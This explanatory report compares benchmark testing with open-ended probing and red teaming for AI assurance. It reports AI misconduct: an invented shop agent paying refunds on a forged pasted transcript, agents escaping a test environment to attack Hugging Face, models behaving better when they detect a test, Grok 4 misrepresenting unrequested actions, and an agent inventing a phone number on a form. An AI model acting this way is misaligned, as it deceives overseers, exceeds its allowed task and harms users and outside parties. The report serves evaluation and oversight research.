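# Open-ended probing and standardized testing in AI assurance

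## Two ways of testing an AI system, and what assurance asks of them

People test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. In fixed-protocol testing, the tester settles the questions, settings and scoring rule before the run, so that someone else can repeat the test later and compare results. In open-ended probing, the tester chooses each step based on what the last one showed, looking for failures that nobody had thought to write a test for. Software engineers call the first scripted testing and the second exploratory testing. Both supply evidence for AI assurance, though they don't fit into it equally well.

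### Assurance and the parties to it

Assurance means giving someone outside the developer justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. The idea comes from engineering, where the international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Under the standard, a claim must be either true or false, concern an unambiguously defined property, and specify the conditions and period it covers. "Our chatbot is safe" is too vague to qualify, but "Until the end of March, with these tools and these instructions, the chatbot will pay out a wrong refund in fewer than one conversation in a thousand" would qualify. Test results are one kind of evidence for a claim, alongside inspections, simulations and audits, and the evidence must be connected to the claim by an argument that an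 auditor can examine.

The developer builds the system, makes the claims about it and usually tests it first. It knows the most about the system and also has the most to gain from a good result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A third-party evaluator is in principle free of that pressure but often sees less of the system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts about 524 companies in the British assurance market, a fairly small share of them third-party firms, and lists clients' reluctance to share information as one of the obstacles third-party firms face.

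Government testing institutes are a newer kind of evaluator. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the most advanced models before and after release, but it is not a regulator. It does not aim to call any system "safe", and it leaves release decisions to the companies. Standards bodies, such as ISO internationally or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, publish mostly voluntary guidance on what makes a good test. Regulators enforce legal duties, which in the EU include testing certain models.

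Someone must give final approval. The engineering standard's term for this role is the approval authority, which is often the buyer in a private deal, or a public body where the law requires approval. This reviewer usually did not observe the testing. An assurance regime is the set of rules, standards, testers and reviewers that together determine which evidence counts towards a claim.

### Evaluation, benchmark, red teaming

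AI testing has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU use it more narrowly, for a set of tasks presented to a model, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They acknowledge in a footnote that others call such a set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves "benchmark" free for one particular kind of evaluation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares a benchmark to a school exam, with a standard set of questions that stays the same over time and grading criteria chosen beforehand.

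A benchmark score depends on the questions and on how the evaluator selects them, formats the prompts, queries the model and scores its responses. The International Network calls this full set of procedures the evaluation protocol. Once the evaluator freezes the protocol, the test is a fixed-protocol test.

Red teaming is adversarial testing that tries to make a system fail or do harm. It can be open-ended or standardized, although people often use the term as another name for open-ended probing. A red team may improvise for a week, or it may run the same thousand stored attacks against every new version of a model and count how many succeed. Open-ended probing can also be non-adversarial, as when a tester plays a confused customer who keeps mixing up two orders.

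In response to a December 2023 NIST request for comments, the testing company Apollo Research distinguished red teaming from benchmarking by what each can establish. Red teaming searches for a capability and tries to show that it exists, without claiming how likely it is to appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates how likely a behaviour is over a range of inputs. The distinction is useful, but it fits improvised red teaming much better than red teaming from a stored list of attacks, which produces a rate like any other fixed test.

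The term "open-ended" is also ambiguous. In the International Network's guidance, an open-ended evaluation has questions with many possible correct responses, so graders need a rubric, a written scale of what a response must contain. An essay exam is open-ended in this sense, even though every candidate gets the same questions. In open-ended probing, the term means that the tester does not yet know what the next question will be.

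### One agent, tested twice

An online shop might want to put a customer-service agent in its chat window. The agent would consist of a language model, the shop's instructions, and tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. An evaluator who tested only the language model would miss the refund tool, which can pay out the shop's money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole systems because users interact with the application and encounter its risks there.

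The shop first hires an evaluator who writes 500 prompts about late parcels, returns and complaints, together with a rubric for grading the replies. Some of the prompts are open-ended ("reply to a customer whose vase arrived broken"), but all are fixed before the test begins. The agent passes 485, a score of 97 per cent. If the prompts are a fair random sample of what customers ask, the true rate probably lies between about 95 and 98 per cent. The shop also receives a file with every prompt, reply and grade, including the 15 failures, and the model version and settings. A competing agent can take the same test. Six months later, a reviewer with access to the same version can repeat it and expect nearly the same score, though not exactly the same replies, since a language model's output varies a little from run to run. The file contains no evidence about how the agent would handle customer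 behaviour unlike anything in the prompts.

Then the shop gives the agent to a skilled tester for a day. Nothing notable happens until around eleven, when the tester mentions that "your colleague promised me a discount yesterday", and the agent apologises and grants the discount without checking. The tester tries the same line to get a refund on an old order, but the agent looks the order up, sees that the return period has passed, and refuses. The tester then pastes in a made-up transcript of yesterday's chat in which a colleague approves the refund, and the agent pays it. By four o'clock the agent has paid out on three orders, one of them belonging to a different customer. None of the 500 prompts contained a forged transcript, because nobody had known that the agent would treat pasted text as a company record.

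A UK government guide, *Exploratory testing* (2016), lists what such a session should leave behind: notes on the bugs, a list of questions and concerns, and any materials the tester used. The tester can also record how the time was split between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. Each failure noted in enough detail for someone else to try to reproduce it is a finding. The shop can't turn three wrongful refunds into a percentage, though, because the session doesn't define what counts as an attempt or how many there were. Another equally good tester might have spent the day on delivery addresses and found nothing, or found a worse failure.

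### The levels in between

These two tests are near opposite ends of a scale. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017) divided this scale into five levels in *Exploratory Testing*, according to what the tester receives at the start. The tester's instructions come in a charter, a short written mission for one session. A charter usually states what to examine and why, and leaves the steps to the tester. Each level below freestyle adds something to the charter and so gives the tester less freedom. The last column of the table applies the scale to the invented shop.

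| Level | What the tester receives | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the thing to test | A login to the chat window |
| High exploration | One or more broad goals as well | "See whether you can get refunds the shop's rules forbid" |
| Medium exploration | Goals plus restrictions, such as set priorities, risks, tools or methods | The same goal, using only false claims about earlier conversations |
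| Low exploration | Test steps as well, with the tester choosing the data | Ask for a refund, wait for the refusal, claim an earlier promise, ask again; the tester picks the order and the words |
| Fully scripted | Test steps and test data | The 500 prompts, word for word |

The scale came from work with 20 practitioners at four companies in Sweden: Axis Communications, Ericsson, Softhouse Consulting and Sony Mobile. One group rewrote a test of memory-card storage at several levels of exploration. The highly exploratory version was a single line naming the feature to verify. The low-exploration version had a list of equipment, a warning that no data must be lost, and five steps from inserting the card to saving. Across the four groups, practitioners judged the more exploratory levels better for finding serious and unknown defects, but worse for reproducing a defect, tracing what the testing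 had covered and showing that a product meets legal requirements. One participant complained that developers want very detailed steps to reproduce a problem. The reply in the groups was that a tester who concentrates on reproducing problems stops exploring.

These are opinions from people who had not all worked at every level, not defect counts like those other researchers have collected in experiments. They are still informative when compared with what companies do. According to the companion paper, *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), 80 to 90 per cent of testing at the companies it covered was scripted. When practitioners there scored the levels against their own priorities, the scores suggested that at least 40 per cent of testing should be at the more exploratory levels.

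AI evaluators mix the levels as well, sometimes within one test. The International Network advises them to try out prompts and settings on a few items, tune on a second set, and take the reported score from a third set that nobody looked at during tuning. Evaluators can adjust the test in response to what they learn until tuning ends, but must then keep everything fixed for the reported score.

### Where the two pull apart

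A reviewer wants the steps of a test written down before the first reply comes in, because this makes auditability and reproducibility easiest to achieve. Auditability is the degree to which someone who was not present can check what was done and whether the conclusion follows. Reproducibility means getting the same result, within stated error, when the test is run again. A plan made in advance also stops the evaluator from seeing the results and then choosing which to count. For this reason, the International Network regards preregistration, agreeing on objectives and methods before collecting data, as best practice.

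Discovery, by contrast, depends on choosing tests based on earlier results. The forged transcript was worth trying only because the agent had already accepted a spoken promise and then balked at a refund, so nobody could have listed that test at the start of the day.

A little notation makes the conflict exact. Call the tester's inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the agent's replies y₁, y₂, y₃. In a fixed-protocol test the whole list of inputs exists before y₁ does. In open-ended probing,

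xₖ₊₁ = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ),

where f is the tester's judgement about what to try next, given everything so far. The reviewer cannot inspect f. It also differs from one tester to the next, and CSET points out that results from human testers vary with expertise, with how well a team works together and even with mood on the day.

Good notes solve part of this problem. With a full log, a reviewer can see the path the tester took and replay the inputs to check that the refund really goes through. But the log can't show which paths the tester would have taken if the third reply had been different. This gap matters little if the tester found a problem, since the reviewer can check that finding on its own. If the tester found nothing, the reviewer has to judge how good the search was, and most of the search was in the tester's head. Automated attack programs reduce this difficulty somewhat, because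 a reviewer can rerun the same program even though it adapts to each reply.

### Which decisions need which evidence

How much the conflict matters depends on what the evidence is for. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute INESIA recommends first asking which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

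Suppose the shop is choosing between two vendors. To compare their agents, it needs evidence from a fixed protocol, with the same prompts and above all the same grading for both. If testers instead spent a day probing each agent, the results would depend on the testers' luck and skill as well as the agents' quality. However, a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly, so the International Network requires identical scoring but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

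For repair, the usefulness of the two methods is nearly reversed. The engineer repairing the agent learns little from "97 per cent" and a lot from the forged transcript, which includes the wording that worked. The 15 failed prompts also help, but they can only show the kinds of fault the evaluator already had in mind. After the repair, the fixed test becomes useful again for checking that the new version hasn't broken what used to work. Participants in the Swedish groups described the same order of work, exploring early and then turning what they learned into scripts for the run-up to release.

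Before release, the shop needs to know how often the agent will go wrong with ordinary customers, and whether it can fail so badly that it shouldn't go live at all. The 500 prompts help answer the first question. The tester answered the second in an afternoon by finding a hole that lets one customer collect another's refund, which is enough to stop the launch whatever the agent's score. If the tester had found nothing, the shop would have had some reassurance, but it would be difficult to quantify. Apollo Research recommends pairing benchmarks with red teaming when assessing potential harm, and it is hard to see a good argument against doing so for release decisions.

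Certification relies most heavily on the fixed protocol. A certifier states that a product meets a written requirement, and must reach the same verdict on the next product that behaves the same way. An agreed procedure helps with this, and so far the agreed procedures for AI are mostly scripted. The draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers only this type of evaluation, which NIST says cannot meet every objective, and the International Network's document excludes red teaming. But a certifier who relied only on the 500 prompts would have certified an agent that pays refunds to anyone with a forged transcript. Certifiers of computer security have faced this problem for longer, and they require evaluators to attack the product as well as run the set tests.

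## How fixed-protocol tests work and what they miss

The shop's score of 97 per cent depended on many choices, and changing almost any of them could have changed the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science went through these choices in order in its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST took comments until the end of March, but no final version seems to have followed, and the Network's guidance still links to the January draft. Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which a program or a second language model grades the replies.

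### From objective to report

The evaluator first writes down the objective, since choosing between two products and estimating the risk of misuse require different questions and statistics. The evaluator then defines the construct, the particular ability or concept that the test is supposed to measure. "Good at refunds" is too loose because it covers at least two abilities, applying the return rules and operating the payment tool. The Network recommends measuring such abilities separately so that one doesn't distort the result for the other. The evaluator also has to argue for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures, by explaining why the tasks and scoring method fit the construct, because there is no formula for it.

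Third-party evaluators often take their items, the individual questions or tasks, from public benchmarks. The International Network advises them to read items by hand where they can and to check that the difficulty suits the models under test. Variety also matters, because an evaluator learns little more from fifty near-copies of one complaint about a late parcel than from one. The number of items limits how small a difference the test can detect, which evaluators can estimate beforehand with a power analysis. Human scores on the same items also help evaluators judge whether a score of 10 per cent is poor or impressive.

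The protocol then specifies how to present the items to the model. This includes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak, while too much tuning on the test items makes any model look better than it is. The three-way division of items described earlier guards against this. The Network suggests two to five items for free experiment, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, and evaluators with many items can tune on a smaller share. Splitting a small test makes its score less precise. If the shop's evaluator had kept only 125 of the 500 prompts for the final score, the margin of error would have doubled from about 1.5 to about 3 percentage points either way.

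Some settings are easy to overlook. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning generally raises the score and the cost. Two companies may serve nominally the same model with different limits on input length, or one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and the results can differ materially. The evaluator also has to record whether the developer's safeguards were on, because a test of dangerous knowledge measures how much the model has when they are off and how much an ordinary user could get from it when they are on.

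The choice of scoring rule can reverse a test's result. Suppose an agent completes a certain task 70 per cent of the time, and the evaluator gives it five independent tries. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 99.8 per cent, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is 17 per cent. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a computer virus should use the first figure, and a shop that wants refunds handled reliably should use the second. Princeton University researchers made this point to NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each task five times and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Between early 2024 and late 2025, they found, the models' accuracy rose steadily but their reliability improved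 only marginally.

Where an item has no single right answer, another language model usually grades the reply against a rubric, and the Network wants human graders to check a sample of the model's grades. Answer keys can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, to test whether agents could tell which tasks they would get right. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent improved on this measure, because agents that had confidently done the job correctly had been losing marks for overconfidence.

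Finally, the evaluator tries the whole set-up on a few items, fixes whatever breaks, runs the test and writes the report. The International Network considers an average score insufficient by itself and asks evaluators to state the uncertainty and keep full logs, including every input and output, the exact model version and the grader's replies.

### The benchmark and the questions it stands for

An accuracy score can answer either of two questions, and evaluators often fail to say which they mean. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), also known as NIST AI 800-3, the distinction is between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular questions. If pᵢ is the chance that the model gets question i right, and there are n questions, then

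benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Benchmark accuracy is a model's average probability of answering correctly across the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is that average across the much larger population of similar questions the evaluator could have asked. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the error bars differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Generalised accuracy is also uncertain because its estimate depends on which questions happened to be included in the test.

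The shop's test shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent always passes 480 of the 500 prompts, always fails 10, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 10. Its expected score is 485, or 97 per cent. The score would usually stay within about 0.6 points of that if the same 500 prompts were rerun. As an estimate of how the agent would do on other prompts of the same sort, 97 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Running every prompt ten times would shrink the margin for reruns to 0.2 points, but the margin for other prompts only to 1.4, because the evaluator would still have only 500 different prompts.

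Benchmark scores can easily mislead a buyer comparing two products. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, one of them GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In these pairs, one model was better at the benchmark's own questions, but the data didn't show that it would be better at new questions of the same kind.

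NIST recommends considering a statistical tool called a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question together. In its simplest form,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

This gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions about the data. It also helps to check the benchmark itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty ratings that question writers gave the questions were only weakly related to their difficulty for the models. On two sets of reasoning puzzles, the models had the same average score, about 83 per cent, but differed in consistency. In the set about reading simple tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. In the set about spotting invalid logic, their results on each question varied more.

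None of this statistics reaches beyond "similar questions", so even a perfect estimate of generalised accuracy would have left the shop's refund hole untouched.

### What the guidance leaves out

The International Network openly excludes several kinds of evaluation from its guidance. Besides red teaming, it leaves out tests of agents, though many of the practices carry over and NIST's draft covers agents in more depth. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can; expert assessment of specialised work; and open-world evaluations, which give a model long tasks in real conditions. The guidance doesn't cover human uplift studies either, which compare people using AI with people who have only, say, internet search. NIST has since begun separate guidance on uplift studies and published a draft, *Towards Best Practices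 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026.

Even the interpretation of results is out of scope. The manual is still useful for measuring capability, but the claims that most worry a reviewer are about what a system will do with its tools, or what people will do with the system. The customer-service agent, which can pay out money, falls largely outside the manual's scope.

The Network also warns that once evaluators have decided to grade by machine, they come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can grade, and can end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they wanted to know. For example, a program can check whether the agent refunded £40, but has a harder time judging whether the agent wore down a customer who was entitled to £40 until she gave up. The Network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, and regards automated tests as a screening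 tool or baseline to use alongside human review.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions, or close copies of them, during training. The model can then score well by remembering. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects, in which a model must study a project's code and repair the bug. In the test, models saw the bug report without the code and had to name the file that needed fixing. The best accuracy was 76 per cent on the benchmark and 53 per cent on projects outside it. Some of the gap could come from differences between the projects, and the 53 per cent result shows that a bug report often contains enough information to identify the file. But a model that names the right file without seeing the code is probably remembering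 at least some of the time.

Models can also find the answers during the test by searching the web or opening a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can prevent web searches by cutting off internet access, but they can't remove a question from a model that has already trained on it, so they usually keep the questions secret.

NIST launched a programme on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations supply data that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme opened with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests. Keeping the data secret has dealt with contamination,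 but the questions are still narrow, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar scores on new data and tasks.

Holding back test data also makes a test less open. A reader of the AITE leaderboard can see that one model beat another, but cannot read the held-back questions, look for mistakes in the answer key or judge whether the task resembles their own. τ-bench's grading errors were found in a benchmark that anyone could inspect. When the data is held back, the public has to rely on NIST to find such errors.

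US policy on the most advanced models is much more secretive. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. In August, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but it published neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

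There are good reasons to keep a list of working cyberattacks secret, but the secrecy need not be total. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models independently. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarised, argues for publishing a test's purpose and method in full while withholding dangerous datasets and details of attacks that work. Either arrangement would give a reviewer more to check than a score alone.

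Evaluators can also rotate items, periodically retiring some and adding new ones. Publishing the retired items restores some openness after a delay. But rotation means that this year's score and last year's come from different tests. Evaluators can link the scores by keeping some items in both versions, but those items stay in use longest and have the most time to leak.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Saturation can happen quickly. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that the best score on SWE-bench rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, while the best score on GPQA rose by 48.9 percentage points over the same period. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 have since become saturated.

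Small differences between scores near the top of the scale mean very little. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 95 per cent answers only about four more correctly than one that scores 93 per cent. As an estimate of performance on similar questions, each score has a margin of error of at least 3 points. A few errors in the answer key could also account for the whole difference.

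How much saturation matters depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the shop has turned the forged transcript into a test item, it wants every future version to pass, so a score of 100 per cent is good news. Saturation is more damaging when a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. Once models pass nearly every item in a test of hacking skill, for example, the test can no longer support that argument, and it can't show how far their skill extends beyond the hardest item.

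The remedy is to write harder items, but fewer people can check them. Only a few experts may be qualified to judge answers to a research-level chemistry question. If those experts also keep the questions private to prevent contamination, outsiders can't check the questions or the answers. Old scores also lose some of their value, because developers may have withdrawn the earlier models before anyone can run the new test on them.

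### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects an evaluation may behave differently from how it would with real users. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests of agents more easily than chat tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the leading models, so its score is a poor guide to what current ones can detect.

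Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested, and these rates alone cannot show how much.

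For this reason, the International Network asks evaluators to report any remarks in which a model says it thinks it is being tested, and to discuss how this could affect the result. It cautions that a model that makes no such remarks may still have detected the test, and that researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure this.

Making the test more like real use helps. The shop's evaluator could take prompts from customer chats, with their typing errors and half-finished sentences, and connect the agent to a convincing copy of the order system. But those chats contain names and addresses, so the shop couldn't publish them unedited. If the shop published a disguised test, later models would also learn what the disguise looks like.

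People who review transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, can catch the model's remarks about being tested, among other things. Reading thousands of transcripts is laborious, so evaluators use a language model to search for suspicious passages and have people check a sample of its judgements. NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers call it a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. But a published transcript reveals the question and often the answer, and developers may then train the next model on it. Letting independent reviewers read the transcripts in confidence avoids most of that risk, but everyone else must then trust the reviewers' findings.

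### Harms without an item

A fixed test grades only what its author thought to ask about. The Princeton researchers went further on τ-bench by having a language model check each transcript for breaches of rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of breach across all the models, which the final accuracy scores could not have shown. The researchers still had to write the list of rules beforehand.

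OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' computers during testing in the summer of 2026, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. OpenAI's models reportedly escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A score that counts the tasks a model completes inside a test would have missed an attack on a company outside it.

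Taylor, who established the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, concludes that powerful systems need consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. Such benchmarks would let outsiders verify that every company had run the same test. They would help less with the problem he starts from, because someone has to foresee a harm before a benchmark can test for it. Evaluators can now write an item about breaking out of a test environment, but if they publish it, the next models may learn to pass it without becoming less likely to attempt something else.

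## How open-ended probing works and why its results are hard to compare

Testers looking for harms that nobody foresaw often work in a loop. They form a suspicion about the system, try something that would strengthen or weaken that suspicion, read the whole response, revise the suspicion, and either pursue it further or move on.

### The exploratory loop

The online shop's tester got the idea for the forged transcript from the agent's record of tool use, which showed that the agent had looked up the order before refusing the refund but had looked up nothing before granting the discount. Perhaps the agent accepted customers' claims only when it had no record to check, and a pasted transcript looks like a record. A grader with a pass-or-fail rubric would have marked the refused refund as a pass and discarded this clue.

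The tester who spent the afternoon on the refund hole made that finding much more serious, but had no time left to look anywhere else. Testers constantly choose between pursuing one finding and looking for others, mostly on instinct.

People can run the loop themselves or have a second AI model run it. They can also give an agent one long real task and do most of their exploring afterwards in the agent's logs.

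### Human experts

Human exploration requires time, testers who know the subject, usually a charter, and access to the system. Access may mean an ordinary chat window, or it may include internal logs and the model's written reasoning. The testers report findings and judge how serious each one is.

Access on the developer's premises is still unusual enough that organisations announce it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, for staff from Transluce, a research organisation, to work inside OpenAI. They will examine how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task).

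In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators studied the records of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The scores could not have revealed either of these things.

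The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, whereas the shop paid for one day of a tester's work. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, and they gave much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that OpenAI had to raise the team's processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. They also ask how the investigators could know that the AI agents' reports were true.

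### AI auditing agents

An AI auditing agent probes a model without a person choosing each step. The best-known open tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then simulates the users and tools that the target (the model under test) interacts with, and chooses each message after seeing the target's last reply. A separate judge model scores the finished transcript for traits such as deceiving the user or helping with harmful requests.

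A seed, like a charter, fixes the goal and leaves the steps open. Most of the human effort goes into writing good seeds. Researchers brainstorm situations, draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite whatever sent the auditor off course. After that, a researcher can test a new idea about a model with what Anthropic calls "only minutes of hands-on effort", though the computing still costs money.

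Open-ended probing produces many transcripts. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each worked through 181 seeds, giving 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic's in-house audit is larger, with 2,300 sessions per model drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the safety report that accompanied an Anthropic model in April 2026. The investigator model can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach from the same point, which a human tester in a live chat window usually can't do.

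Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored high for deceiving users in Petri 2.0, so the researchers read the transcripts to find out why. Grok 4 would do something nobody had asked for and then, when questioned, misrepresent what it had done. It did this more often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic does not claim that set tests had missed this pattern, but they could have. The revealing question was about an unrequested action the model had just taken, so nobody could have written it in advance.

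Models sometimes recognise that an auditor is testing them, a problem that also affects benchmarks. Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seeds to be more realistic. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed they had noticed the test by a median of 47.3 per cent. However, making the scenarios more realistic meant putting the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounding them with dull material, and some models missed them. Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the revised audit, probably partly because they missed these opportunities.

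Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that Petri had moved to a non-profit evaluation group, which Anthropic hopes will make the tool's results look neutral to rival companies. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on, audits a model inside the software people use it with, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the real instructions and tools. Petri's third version also includes Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in more depth.

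Researchers test these auditors on models built with known faults, because nobody knows what an auditor should find in an ordinary model. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it denies when asked directly. An investigator agent's success depended heavily on its tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help once the agent had to decide when to use them. The most useful tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, so varied prompts seem to matter at least as much as looking inside the model.

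*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail against the *AuditBench* models trained hardest to hide. A report of no problems from such an auditor is therefore weak reassurance about a model that conceals things.

Auditors can also report problems that don't exist. When Rosu and Wang trained AI auditors with rewards for how alarming the transcript looked, or simply for identifying a planted behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Training went better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and half of the practice targets had nothing wrong with them. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the framing and the situation and treating each reply as a data point, whereas the badly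 rewarded ones had pressured the target to confess. Human testers who are paid per finding presumably have some of the same incentive to exaggerate.

### Open-world evaluations

Some evaluators give an agent a long task in the real world and closely study the few runs they can afford. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these open-world evaluations and lists five features, though an evaluation needn't have them all: a live setting with real users or services, a task that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, permission for people to step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and close reading of logs instead of a single score. In these evaluations, the agent takes most of the steps, and the evaluators explore mainly by reading what it did.

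One argument for open-world evaluation is that benchmarks can mislead. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can overstate ability. Scores can also understate ability when an agent that could have done the work gets stuck on a login check or a usage limit. In an open-world evaluation, a person can clear the obstacle, record it and let the agent continue.

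For their first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They wanted to test how well the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and waiting involved in publishing software, more than its programming. The agent had a computer, a developer account and an email address. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, and the researchers did two practice runs before the evaluation.

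The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied.

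The run was a success by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which was publication. But the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details elsewhere in the run. Apple didn't notice, and a test that recorded only the outcome would have missed it too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their instructions may have contributed, since they had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. That makes the episode harder to generalise from, but a business could easily give an agent the same instruction.

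Other open-world evaluations have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to task difficulty. In one experiment, it cost about $20,000 for Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Few evaluators could afford to repeat that a hundred times to measure a success rate.

### What depends on the tester, the time and the access

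Developers now routinely probe their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring, and acknowledges that each has limitations. The main limitation of probing is that its results are hard to compare.

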